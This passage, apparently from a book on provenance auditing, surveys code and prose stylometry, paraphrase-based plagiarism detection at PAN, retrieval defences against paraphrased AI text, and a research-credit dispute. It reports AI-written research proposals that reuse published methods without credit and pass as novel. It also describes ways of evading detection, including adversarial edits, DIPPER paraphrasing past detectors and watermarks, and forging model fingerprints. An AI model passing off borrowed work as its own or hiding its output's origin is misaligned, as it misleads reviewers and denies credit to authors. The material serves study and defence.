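| 250, from 2012 | The same nine for everyone | 96.8% |
| 250, from several years | Mixed | 98.0% |
| 1,600, from several years | Mixed | 92.8% |

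Guessing among 250 programmers would be right 0.4% of the time. The 98% is the least useful of these figures for judging style, because the researchers think the mixed problems gave the classifier extra clues. The 2012 result is the most convincing, because the researchers had chosen the features using only the 2014 programs. Syntactic features contributed most to the accuracy. In a test with 62 programmers, the classifier reached 96% using only syntactic features, compared with 89% using layout and lexical features together.

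A Python version with only syntactic features was much less accurate, picking the correct programmer from 229 candidates 54% of the time. The correct programmer was among its top five candidates 76% of the time, which could still save an investigator a lot of work.

In all these tests, the true author was guaranteed to be among the candidates. An auditor rarely has that guarantee, and some candidate always gets the most votes, just as some project always ranked first in Launder-Bench. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore tried rejecting any attribution that won less than 15% of the votes. With 30 candidates, this correctly rejected all 420 programs by outsiders, but one was rejected very narrowly, with 14.7%.

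They also tested whether a classifier could tell if one particular person, whom they called Mallory, had written a disputed program. They trained it on samples by her and eight other programmers, then gave it new programs by her and by a stranger. It attributed all of Mallory's programs to her, but also 18% of the stranger's. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues conclude that a program classified as hers is hers "with high probability". If Mallory and a stranger were equally likely authors beforehand, the probability would be 1/(1 + 0.18), or 85%, which is too low to support an accusation by itself.

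### Obfuscated and compiled code

Stunnix, a commercial obfuscator, replaces names and removes comments and spaces. Accuracy in identifying authors among 20 programmers stayed at about 99% after their code was obfuscated, because Stunnix doesn't change a program's structure and the syntactic features survived.

Tigress, a research tool, obfuscates code by turning each function into bytecode and adding an interpreter to run it. In a test with 20 programmers, this reduced the accuracy of authorship attribution from 96% to 67%, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. Pairs of nodes in the syntax tree, the best features on ordinary code, correctly attributed only 19% of the obfuscated programs when used alone. But the obfuscated programs ran nine times slower and were unreadable, so nobody could pass one off as normal source code.

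Compilation also removes much of what a stylometrist would use. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, explains in its 2015 abstract that compilers discard variable names and may rearrange a program to make it faster. Compiled programs still retain some of their authors' habits. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) review this line of work in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* and conclude that attribution is less accurate for compiled programs than for source code but far better than chance.

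### Programmers who imitate one another

In *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018) asked 28 programmers to mislead a stylometrist, which neither obfuscator was designed to do. Each participant studied code by two contest programmers and edited a program by one to look like the work of the other. Simko and colleagues tested 27 of the edited programs on the classifier built by Caliskan-Islam's group, retrained on 5, 20 or 50 authors. The participants had no training in imitation and did not know how the classifier worked.

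They distinguished between masking, where the classifier no longer identifies the original author, and forgery, where it identifies the intended victim as the author, so every successful forgery is also a successful mask.

| | First attempt | After trying the classifier and editing further |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 73% | 80% |
| Forgery | 61% | 70% |

Masking became easier as the number of candidates grew. It succeeded 77% of the time with five authors and 87% with 50. A larger pool gives the classifier more wrong names to choose from, and an auditor who considers many possible authors will face the same problem.

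The edits were mostly small. Participants renamed variables, moved declarations, changed the indentation and copied whole lines from the victim's other programs. Almost none changed the algorithm. JPlag ignores names and layout, so it might still have matched many of the forgeries to the programs they came from. Style analysis and similarity detection are vulnerable to different edits, so an auditor has reason to use both.

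Software can also choose the edits, as in the attack on code attribution that Erwin Quiring, Alwin Maier and Konrad Rieck published in 2019. According to Bisztray and colleagues, adversarial edits misled both the Caliskan-Islam classifier and a later neural network in 99% of attempts. Quiring and colleagues report that attribution accuracy fell from over 88% to 1%.

Unlike masking, forgery puts the blame on an innocent person. *Adversarial Authorship Attribution in Open-Source Projects* describes an attack that imitates a chosen developer's coding style to deceive attribution systems. Open-source developers are easy targets because anyone can download and study years of their work. If someone had a reason to frame the person a classifier names, the auditor needs evidence that is harder to fake than style, such as the project's access logs.

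### Language models as judges of coding style

Recent classifiers often start from a language model already trained on a large amount of code. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven such models on 12,000 pieces of code by 463 developers. Average accuracy was 96% on five collections of contest programs and open-source code.

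The sixth collection was much harder. It contained short solutions by 198 people to problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and the best model, DeepSeek-Coder, was right 74% of the time. Accuracy depended heavily on length:

| Length in tokens | DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 50% |
| 51–100 | 63% |
| 101–200 | 73% |
| 201–500 | 76% |
| 501–1,000 | 82% |

Dipongkor and colleagues recommend at least 200 tokens for reliable attribution, and Ana's and Chloe's functions are both far shorter. Many of the errors also came from tasks that leave programmers little choice. In one, programmers had to check whether a number is a power of two, and most used the same fast method, so their solutions looked alike.

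A general model can attempt to identify a programmer without special training. Bisztray and colleagues cite work by Choi and colleagues in which GPT-4 named the right programmer 65% to 69% of the time among more than 500 candidates, given one code sample from each. A trained classifier is more accurate, but an auditor often has only one or two samples.

### Language models as rewriters of code

Dipongkor and colleagues also used GPT-4o to disguise the LeetCode solutions. They had it make 28 kinds of edit, such as renaming variables or converting loops, one kind at a time. They submitted the rewrites to LeetCode to confirm that the code still worked, then checked that GPT-4o had made the requested change and no other. Of 114,016 rewrites, 35,498 passed.

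The rewrites misled the six fully trained language models 16% to 29% of the time. DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate of the six on ordinary code, was the easiest of them to mislead. The rewrites misled an older neural network 42% of the time and a seventh language model, which the researchers could only partly train, 57% of the time. Edits that changed more of the code generally succeeded more often.

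These rates probably understate how much a language model can alter a programmer's style. A user who asks for a rewrite normally gets many changes at once, and GPT-4o is an old model that broke more than half of the programs it edited.

The choice of edit also matters a great deal. Dipongkor and colleagues ran ALERT, an existing attack that only renames variables but chooses the new names with the classifier's underlying language model. It misled five of the classifiers between 67% and 80% of the time, compared with 18% to 25% for GPT-4o's renaming. So a classifier that withstands ordinary renaming may still fail against someone who knows how it works. A court or company that relies on a published classifier should assume that a determined copyist has studied it.

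Pordanesh and Tan gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more freedom, asking them to change the code's style in general or to translate it into another language and back. But they used only ten Java samples, and their classifier identified repositories rather than individual authors, so their experiment provides little evidence about how well a person's style survives.

### Which model wrote the code

When a model writes or rewrites a program, the most visible habits in the code may be the model's. Bisztray and colleagues had eight language models write 32,000 C programs and trained a classifier to tell the models apart. It was right 95% of the time when distinguishing five models from different companies, and 98% of the time when distinguishing two closely related models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

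Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, extended the test to 20 models. Each model wrote ten programs for each of 250 tasks. The researchers then shortened all the names in one set of copies ("mangled" code), and in another they obfuscated the programs and partly restored them. Their best overall classifier gave these results:

| Code | Five GPT models | Twenty models |
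|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.8% | 86.0% |
| Mangled | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| Obfuscated, then partly restored | 89.9% | 79.9% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 88.5%, for the original code with 20 models. Names and comments account for only a small part of the signal. Tihanyi and colleagues also compared how values pass from one variable to another, which renaming does not change. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of programs by GPT-4o had a median similarity of 0.46, while pairs with one program by GPT-4o and one by GPT-5 had a median of 0.11.

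All these programs came through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. To check that the service had not added a hidden mark to the programs, Tihanyi and colleagues tested another classifier on 500 programs for new tasks, obtained directly from OpenAI. Its accuracy dropped by only one or two points. A more serious limitation is that the 20-model classifier assigns every program to one of those models, even if a person or a newly released model wrote it. The researchers also did not test deliberate imitation of another model's style.

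Knowing which model produced an output is useful to a provenance audit mainly as background. A classifier might confirm that Claude wrote chardet 7.0.0, but nobody disputes that, and the result would be the same whether or not Claude had read the old code. A classifier could still help by showing whether the source and the suspected copy come from the same model. If they do, the independent programs used for comparison should come from that model too.

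When a second model rewrites a text or program, it becomes harder even to tell whether a human or a machine wrote the original. Bisztray and colleagues describe CodeMirage, a test in which detectors of AI-written code scored an F1 of 0.95 on unaltered programs but only 0.65 after another model had paraphrased them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* that someone can also choose a different model and rewrite the text so that classifiers attribute it to that model.

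### Disguising a prose style

Simko and colleagues based their experiment on an earlier one with prose. In 2012 Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt asked people without special training to disguise their own writing style and then to imitate a famous author. Classifiers that were usually accurate did poorly on both kinds of text.

PAN, a series of text forensics contests, later included a similar task for software called author masking, in which programs had to paraphrase a text so that attribution software could no longer identify its author. Martin Potthast and colleagues ran a large evaluation of such programs and of author-detection methods. Simko and colleagues cite this evaluation as the main survey of disguise and imitation in prose.

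Disguising a writing style can leave its own traces. Afroz and colleagues went back to the texts from the 2012 experiment and identified linguistic features that change when people hide who they are. They used these features to train a classifier that detects such disguise. A group led by Patrick Juola reached similar results.

An auditor can use such a classifier to detect that someone has tampered with a text, but not to recover the original or identify who wrote it. Style can also change for innocent reasons, such as when a programmer runs a formatting tool or a job applicant has a friend rewrite a cover letter.

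People who look for disguised authorship also start to suspect genuine work. Simko and colleagues gave 21 other programmers genuine and forged code and asked who had written each program. The forgeries fooled them 57% of the time. When the researchers warned them that some programs might be forged, that figure dropped to 24%, but their accuracy on the genuine programs also fell, from 93% to 76%. In a final task, the participants had to choose between a forgery and a genuine program by the victim that solved the same problem, and they chose wrongly 53% of the time, no better than chance.

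### Three hundred personal stories

Ordinary users of language models now change their style without intending to hide it. Tom van Nuenen's *Voice Under Revision* (April 2026) measures how much of a writer's style survives when a model improves a text. He took 300 true personal stories, averaging 244 words, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each one.

GPT-5.4 changed the opening of one story from "We'd been friends since year 9" to "We had been friends since Year 9". When models were asked only to improve a story and preserve its meaning, contractions fell by 31% on average and "I", "my" and similar words by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Van Nuenen chose 13 such measures in advance, including the share of function words, and all three models shifted each one in the same direction.

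He then tested whether the remaining style was enough to find the original. For each rewrite, he measured the distance to all 300 original stories and checked whether the right one was closest. He based the distance mostly on statistics of character *n*-grams, such as how varied they were, along with average word length. He repeated the test with Burrows' Delta.

| Rewriter | Matched by character statistics | Matched by Burrows' Delta |
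|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.3% | 15.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Chance | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The character statistics matched 43 of GPT-5.4's 300 rewrites to the right original, five of Claude's and three of Gemini's. Guessing would match one. GPT-5.4's rewrites were easier to match because it changed the stories least, by less than half as much as Gemini on the 13 measures.

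Van Nuenen points out that this is not a standard test of authorship, because he had only one story by each person. He could not measure how well the same features would match two unaltered stories by one writer. That match rate might also be low for texts this short, so the results don't show how much of the failure is due to the rewriting. The gap between GPT-5.4 and the other two models is more informative, because all three rewrote the same stories and their versions were compared with the same 300 candidates.

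Asking the model to keep the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%, but most of the measures still moved in the same direction. Models were better at limiting their additions, such as emotional words, than at keeping the function words and first-person pronouns they tend to remove. Burrows' Delta relies on function words, so a writer who asks for a light edit may still lose much of the evidence that would identify them.

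The changes move texts in the same direction, which could help an auditor suspect that a model had edited a text but makes the writers harder to tell apart. Claude reduced the variation between stories in 78% of the 58 features that van Nuenen examined, and Gemini did so in 74%.

The models changed the stories' style much more than their content. Van Nuenen used a neural network that turns sentences into lists of numbers to compare the meanings of the originals and the rewrites. The average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of stories. An auditor who compared events, such as a breakup over the phone in the year after leaving school, would probably have found most of the originals that the stylistic measures missed.

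## Paraphrased text and borrowed ideas

Comparing the events in two stories is easy with both texts in hand, but an auditor usually has only the suspicious one and must look for its source among thousands or millions of others. Plagiarism detection therefore works in two stages, which *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) lists as source retrieval and text alignment. Retrieval searches a collection and returns a short list of candidates. Alignment then compares the suspicious text closely with each candidate and marks matching passages. The suspicious text may merge several source paragraphs into one or expand one into several.

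Alignment works only on the candidates that retrieval returns, so a source that retrieval misses stays missed however good the second stage is.

### What each rewording removes

Take this sentence from a made-up news story: "The council closed the bridge in May after engineers found cracks in two cables, and ferries carried commuters all summer." Here are three rewordings:

1. "In May the city council closed its bridge because engineers found two cables with cracks, and commuters used ferries all summer."
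2. "Officials shut a river crossing that spring when inspectors spotted damage to a pair of supports, leaving people to travel to work by boat until September."
3. "People went to work by boat until September. Inspectors had spotted damage to a pair of supports that spring, so officials shut a river crossing."

| Rewording | Shared runs of three words | Shared words, out of 18 | Order of the points |
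|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 16 | Closure, cause, result |
| 2 | None | None | Closure, cause, result |
| 3 | None | None | Result, cause, closure |

A detector that looks for shared runs of words fails on the first rewording, even though nearly all the vocabulary is unchanged. One that counts shared words fails on the second. One that follows the sequence of points could still link the second to the source, but would struggle with the third. The third keeps only the facts and how one led to another, which any reporter who covered the closure would also have.

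Real paraphrases rarely go that far. A model that rewords a physics article usually keeps the technical terms, names and numbers, because changing them would change the meaning.

### Comparing meaning

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a sentence. Training adjusts the network until sentences with the same meaning get similar lists, whatever their wording. The usual way to compare two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

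similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The top multiplies the lists number by number and adds the products. Each length on the bottom is the square root of the sum of a list's squares. Lists that point the same way score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. With made-up lists of only two numbers:

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the source |
|---|---|---|
| The source sentence | (3, 4) | 1 |
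| The third rewording | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Another reporter's own account of the closure | (5, 12) | 0.97 |
| A soup recipe | (4, −3) | 0 |

Comparing embeddings detects the third rewording, even though it shares no words with the source. But the independent account scores slightly higher, as Chloe's function did against Ana's. An embedding represents what a sentence is about, and both reporters wrote about the same bridge.

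How serious this is depends on how similar independently written text is. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, measured similarity with one embedding model, using novels that several people had translated into English. Two translations of the same paragraph scored 0.76 on average, while random pairs of paragraphs from the same book scored only 0.09. Coming from the same book is therefore not enough to give two paragraphs a high score. Paragraphs from two research papers on the same narrow subject are a harder test.

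### Paraphrased paragraphs at PAN 2025

PAN, the contest series that also ran the author-masking task, held plagiarism contests from 2009 to 2015 and revived them in 2025 for text paraphrased by language models. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers paired each of many scientific articles with the most similar other article they could find. They then replaced some of the paragraphs in one with a model's paraphrases of paragraphs from the other. Entrants received both articles, so the contest tested only alignment.

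About a quarter of the pairs were controls, in which a model had reworded some of one article's own paragraphs without using the other article. Flagging one of these pairs was a false positive.

The contest's main score, plagdet, starts from F1, which combines recall (how much of the copied text a method finds) and precision (how much of the text it flags really is copied). Plagdet also penalises a method that reports one copied passage in several pieces:

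plagdet = F1 / log₂(1 + granularity)

Granularity is the average number of times a method reports each passage it finds. If that number is 1, the penalty disappears. These are some of the results, averaged so that long and short passages count equally:

| Method | Recall | Precision | Plagdet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq embeddings | 83% | 45% | 0.53 |
| Yukino, the best contest entry | 46% | 45% | 0.45 |
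| Qwen2 embeddings | 54% | 18% | 0.26 |
| Llama embeddings | 40% | 14% | 0.21 |
| Shared word runs, a method from 2012 | 5% | 54% | 0.06 |

Searching for matching runs of words almost completely failed on paraphrased text. Linq, an embedding model built for text search, found most of the copied text, but more than half of what it flagged had not been copied. The organisers added Linq after the contest, and it performed better overall than any of the four teams' entries.

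The models had paraphrased the copied paragraphs at three levels. They were asked for a plain paraphrase of 60% of the paragraphs and a thorough reformulation of 30%. For the remaining 10%, they were asked to rephrase the paragraph completely and were also given the preceding paragraph, so that the result would fit its new surroundings. Almost every method found the most copies at the first level and the fewest at the third.

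The embedding methods did poorly on the controls. The one based on Llama flagged reworded but genuine paragraphs about twice as often as copied ones, so a paragraph it flagged was more likely to be genuine than copied. Qwen2 had the same fault to a lesser degree. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think this happened because the two articles in each pair were already similar, so many of their paragraphs were close in meaning without any copying. The contest entries did better, flagging genuine paragraphs less often than copied ones.

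In PAN's 2014 contest, most entries scored above 0.8. Greiner-Petter and colleagues could not tell whether the 2025 scores were lower because the paraphrases were harder to match or because the entrants used simpler methods. Nearly all the 2025 methods did worse when they ran them on PAN's 2012 collection than on the new one. On the 2012 collection, the old search for runs of words had a precision of 93% but found only 24% of the copied text. A detector's published score is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on another kind of rewriting.

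### Finding the sources of merged papers at PAN 2026

The 2026 contest tested retrieval. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models merge two to four related articles into a new paper. Entrants had to find the new paper's sources among 100,000 scientific articles.

The organisers made two sets of papers. For the main set, four models merged the articles one after another, and the organisers kept the best 200 results. For the second set, a single model, GPT-OSS 120B, received three articles at once and wrote the paper in one go. This gave 543 papers, which the organisers did not select for quality. The table shows the share of true sources that each method placed among its first ten results:

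| Method | Main set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| JLP: words and embeddings, one sentence at a time | 85% | Not run |
| FosuAI: words, one paragraph at a time | 63% | 78% |
| BM25: words, whole paper | 58% | 55% |
| Linq embeddings | 45% | 53% |
| Matching numbers | 17% | 9% |

BM25 is a standard, decades-old search formula that scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains, with more weight on rare words. It beat the embedding model that had done best the year before. Greiner-Petter and colleagues attribute this result to the terminology of physics and computer science, which often survives heavy paraphrasing. Most of the successful entries combined BM25 with embeddings.

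JLP, the winning team, also found that searching with one sentence at a time worked better than searching with any longer passage. This makes sense because a single sentence in a merged paper probably comes from one source, while a page may mix terms from all the sources.

When a model merged articles one after another, most teams often found the last article but missed the first two, whose content the model had rewritten at least twice. JLP still found the first two in many cases, so their traces were weak but detectable.

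The 85% needs a large qualification because the organisers had selected the main set partly for traceability. Two language models scored each paper on several criteria, including how many clues it contained to its sources, and a third used these scores to pick the final 200. Even so, every method failed on one of the 200. Its abstract was about digital health tools and mental well-being, while its sources discussed turning stories into video and a type of image-recognition network. The sources are causally linked to the paper because the model was given them, but the paper seems to contain nothing from them.

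The second set probably contains more papers like this. Several methods found a larger share of the sources there, but they were worse at putting a true source first, and there were more papers on which most methods failed. The organisers did not use this set for the main ranking because they were unsure whether every paper in it still contained enough source material to count as plagiarism.

Neither set measures false accusations, because every paper had real sources to find and no method was tested on an original paper. An auditor could use these systems to list candidates, but would still need the comparison with independent work that Launder-Bench makes for code.

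### Searching everything a model has written

Retrieval works much better when the collection is certain to include the text the auditor is looking for. Krishna and colleagues showed this in 2023 while studying a different question, whether a text came from a language model at all.

Most tools for detecting AI-written text looked for statistical signs of machine writing. Krishna and colleagues built a model called DIPPER that paraphrases whole paragraphs, and tested the tools on GPT-2 text before and after paraphrasing. They set each tool to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. DetectGPT, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the exact wording than to slight variations on it, recognised 70.3% of the originals and 4.6% of the most heavily paraphrased versions. Detection of a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the model adds as it writes, fell from 100% to 57%. Those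 tools and models are now old, but paraphrase can weaken any detector that depends on word choice, because it changes the words.

The proposed defence was for the company that runs a model to save every output. Anyone with a suspicious text could ask the company to search this store, and a close enough match would show that the text came from the model. In a test with answers to 3,000 questions, the search used either BM25 or embeddings:

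| Model that wrote the answers | Best other detector | Search by embeddings | Search by BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 55.8% | 87.7% | 97.8% |
| OPT-13B | 51.4% | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.1% | 85.1% | 96.2% |

All figures are for the heaviest paraphrases. The human texts used to set the 1% false positive rate were answers to the same questions, so this test did compare derived texts with independent work on the same task. As at PAN 2026, plain word matching beat embeddings. DIPPER kept enough of the vocabulary that a paraphrased answer still resembled its own original more than anything else in the store.

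A popular service produces far more than 3,000 texts, so Krishna and colleagues repeated the test with larger stores. As the store grew from one million to 15 million texts, detection fell only from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages in the style of old books, but from 90.0% to 80.4% for passages in the style of Wikipedia. As in Launder-Bench, a larger collection brings more chance matches, so the threshold has to rise. BM25 also found less than a quarter of the paraphrases when it had only 20 words to search for, and its results levelled off at about 50 words.

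A complete store makes the task easier because the search has to find one particular text, which is certain to be there. A statistical detector has to recognise machine writing in general, which gets harder as models write more like people.

Completeness also gives meaning to a failed search. Suppose that an auditor thinks it equally likely that a paraphrased passage came from the model or from a person. If the search finds 97.3% of the model's passages and wrongly matches 1% of human ones, then after a failed search the probability that the model wrote the passage is

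0.027 / (0.027 + 0.99) = 3%.

Suppose the store holds only half of the model's outputs, and the search matches the missing half no more often than it matches human texts. The search finds about 49% of the model's passages, and after a failed search, the probability that the model produced the passage is 34%. Nobody has a complete store of everything a writer could have read, so a failed search for an ordinary plagiarist's source is weak evidence of originality.

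The method has limits that no search algorithm can remove. Only the company can run it, and nobody can store what users generate with a model on their own computers. Even a yes-or-no answer could reveal something about other people's private conversations. Repeated paraphrasing also weakens the method. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of such searches by 75%. According to the survey, it remained unclear whether the search had missed texts with the same meaning or the paraphrasing had changed the meaning.

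A match also shows that a passage came from the model, but not which book or article the model drew on, so it establishes less than most provenance audits are meant to.

### Borrowed methods in AI-written research

A research paper can take another paper's method and describe it in entirely new terms. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) tested how often AI-written research does this. In an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated AI-written research proposals as more novel than those written by people. Gupta and Pruthi instead told their experts to presume plagiarism and search for the source.

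Thirteen experts in language technology examined 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 36 of them using Si's system, on topics the experts had named as their specialities. The other 14 were examples that developers had published to show what their systems could do, four from Si's study and ten from a system called The AI Scientist. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that the document had put together a large part of its method from two or three papers without crediting them.

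Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and asked the earlier papers' authors to check these cases. The authors confirmed 12 of the 50, or 24%. The figure is 36% if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors. Five of the 14 published examples were among the confirmed cases.

One of these five proposals suggested measuring how sure a language model is of its answers by building a "resonance graph". The experts matched it step by step to a 2023 paper by Zhen Lin and colleagues, which calls the same object a "weighted adjacency matrix". Lin's group agreed that the two matched. The reviewers in Si's study had read the proposal without noticing the match.

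To test automatic tools, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers. They then asked two language models to recognise the plagiarism under three conditions:

| Model | Given the source | Searching for the source | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 68.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 51.3% | 1.3% |

GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the disguised versions. On a sample of 36, Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million papers, recognised none. For the documents that the experts had caught, OpenScholar listed the true source of one and Turnitin of none.

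The drop between the first two columns shows that retrieval is the weak stage. Both models usually identified the borrowed method once they had the right paper, but they often failed to find that paper. The figures in the first column are less impressive than they look because the test contained no original proposals, so a tool that called everything plagiarism would have scored 100%.

Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that the 24% figure may be too high because they told the experts to presume plagiarism. In four cases, researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the score by two points or more. These researchers are a useful check, but they also have an interest in the outcome, since a confirmed case credits them with the idea.

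A more basic gap is that nobody examined human proposals with the same suspicion. Researchers also reinvent or borrow methods without credit, and if experts found close precedents for 20% of human proposals, the 24% found for AI proposals would be unremarkable. The study shows that AI-written documents can pass as novel when they aren't, but not that they borrow more than people do. The model tested was from 2024, so the share may be quite different for current models.

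The study does not prove that the ideas were derived from earlier work either, since a model could arrive at a known method independently. A process record could help, because Si's system first retrieves published papers on the topic and gives them to the model. A log of that step would show whether Lin's paper was among them. Even if it was not, the model could have known the paper from training.

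### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

In September 2026, a dispute arose over ideas supposedly borrowed from unpublished work. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics asks whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning that a fluid that starts out moving smoothly reaches infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI published a proof that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same approach and had already obtained a blowup with such a force for the Euler equations, a simpler version without viscosity.

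OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account, and Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports both sides. They give these dates:

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that others have solved two Millennium problems, and sets its agents to work | OpenAI |
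| 5 September | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | Buckmaster and OpenAI's researchers talk | Both |
| 8 September | OpenAI publishes | Both |

Buckmaster gave two reasons for concern. The first was the method, because almost nobody else he knew of was working on the version with an outside force. He wrote that hearing the word "forced" was "a bright red flag". The second was that he and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them, and said he got no answer about training. He also wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether the company had used his data, and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

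Buckmaster alleges that in the talks on 6 September, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, twice pushed to remove Alpöge as an author. He says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. Live Science says it is unclear whether Buckmaster used Codex under an enterprise agreement or as an individual customer, which may determine whether his drafts were available for training.

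OpenAI says it gave separate groups of agents every version of the official problem, including those that allow a force. If so, the agents did not need a hint from the pair to try using one.

OpenAI also argues that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result, unlike the pair's, needs no outside force. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different", but Buckmaster disputes this.

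If a panel of mathematicians compared the proofs and found the same method in both, there would be an innocent explanation, because the method was already public and both proofs could have drawn on it. Scientific American credits the approach, called "forcing", to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on their work. The European Mathematical Society (2026) also describes OpenAI's solution as close to a strategy suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found the papers on their own.

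Even if the panel found that the proofs differed, the model could still have borrowed from the drafts. It could have learned from a draft which approach looked promising and then worked out the details in its own way. Evidence of borrowing would be much stronger if OpenAI's proof contained a distinctive step otherwise found only in the pair's private drafts. Even then, the panel could not tell whether the step came from training, a prompt or independent discovery.

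OpenAI acknowledges one influence, a rumour that prompted it to start work and that it later realised was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Altman wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." By the company's own account, the pair's work affected what it attempted and when. Comparing proofs could not reveal this kind of influence, and whether it deserves credit depends on the customs of mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a mere rumour can set off such an effort.

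The remaining questions are about what happened inside OpenAI, and records could settle several of them. Dated prompts would show whether anyone had passed on details of the pair's approach. The agents' 2.7 million messages about the problem, together with logs of the pages they opened, would show when they started using the method and whether they had just read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. A list of training data might show whether it included the Codex sessions, though removing names and other identifying details makes such data harder to trace. The pair's dated drafts would show what could have been learned from those sessions at each point.

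OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of its prompts. Those would help them check Bubeck's statement that the company did not use their prompts or proofs to prompt its models, but not whether it used them in training. OpenAI also holds the training records, and Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. Finding his sessions in the training data would show only that the model had access to them. To show that the proof was derived from those sessions, an investigator would also have to show that the model would not have produced it without them.

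## Tracing a language model's output to its training text

An auditor with a model's full training data would still have to match one output to one text among billions. Outputs that repeat a training text word for word are the easiest to trace, and most research on tracing starts with them.

### How researchers measure memorisation

A model has memorised a text if someone can recover the text from the model. Researchers usually show this by extraction, or getting the model to output the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test. A researcher takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (about 38 English words).

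A model normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities that it calculates, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations. Cooper and colleagues therefore compute the probability of the exact continuation:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the correct first token, *p*₂ is the probability of the correct second token given the first, and so on. If every token has a probability of 90%, *p* is about 0.5%, so roughly one attempt in 200 will reproduce the passage. If every token has a probability of 50%, *p* falls to about one in a quadrillion.

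Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing it word for word. For a 50-token passage, that requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Most sentences could continue in many ways, so a model almost never reaches that average unless it has learned the passage. An early Llama model had a 35% chance of reproducing one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* word for word, so it would need about three attempts on average.

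Anyone can do this calculation for an open-weight model, because its files are free to download. Companies that sell access to a model often withhold its token probabilities, so outsiders have to judge by its outputs.

### One changed word in five

Suppose the training data contains the news sentence from the previous section, and a model outputs it with every fifth word replaced:

| | |
|---|---|
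| Training text | The council closed the **bridge** in May after engineers **found** cracks in two cables, **and** ferries carried commuters all **summer**. |
| Output | The council closed the **crossing** in May after engineers **spotted** cracks in two cables, **while** ferries carried commuters all **season**. |

The longest run the two sentences share is four words. A search for the whole sentence, or for any five words of it in a row, finds no match.

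A near-match test can use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Four replacements are enough here, and the sentence has 20 words, so

similarity = 1 − 4/20 = 80%.

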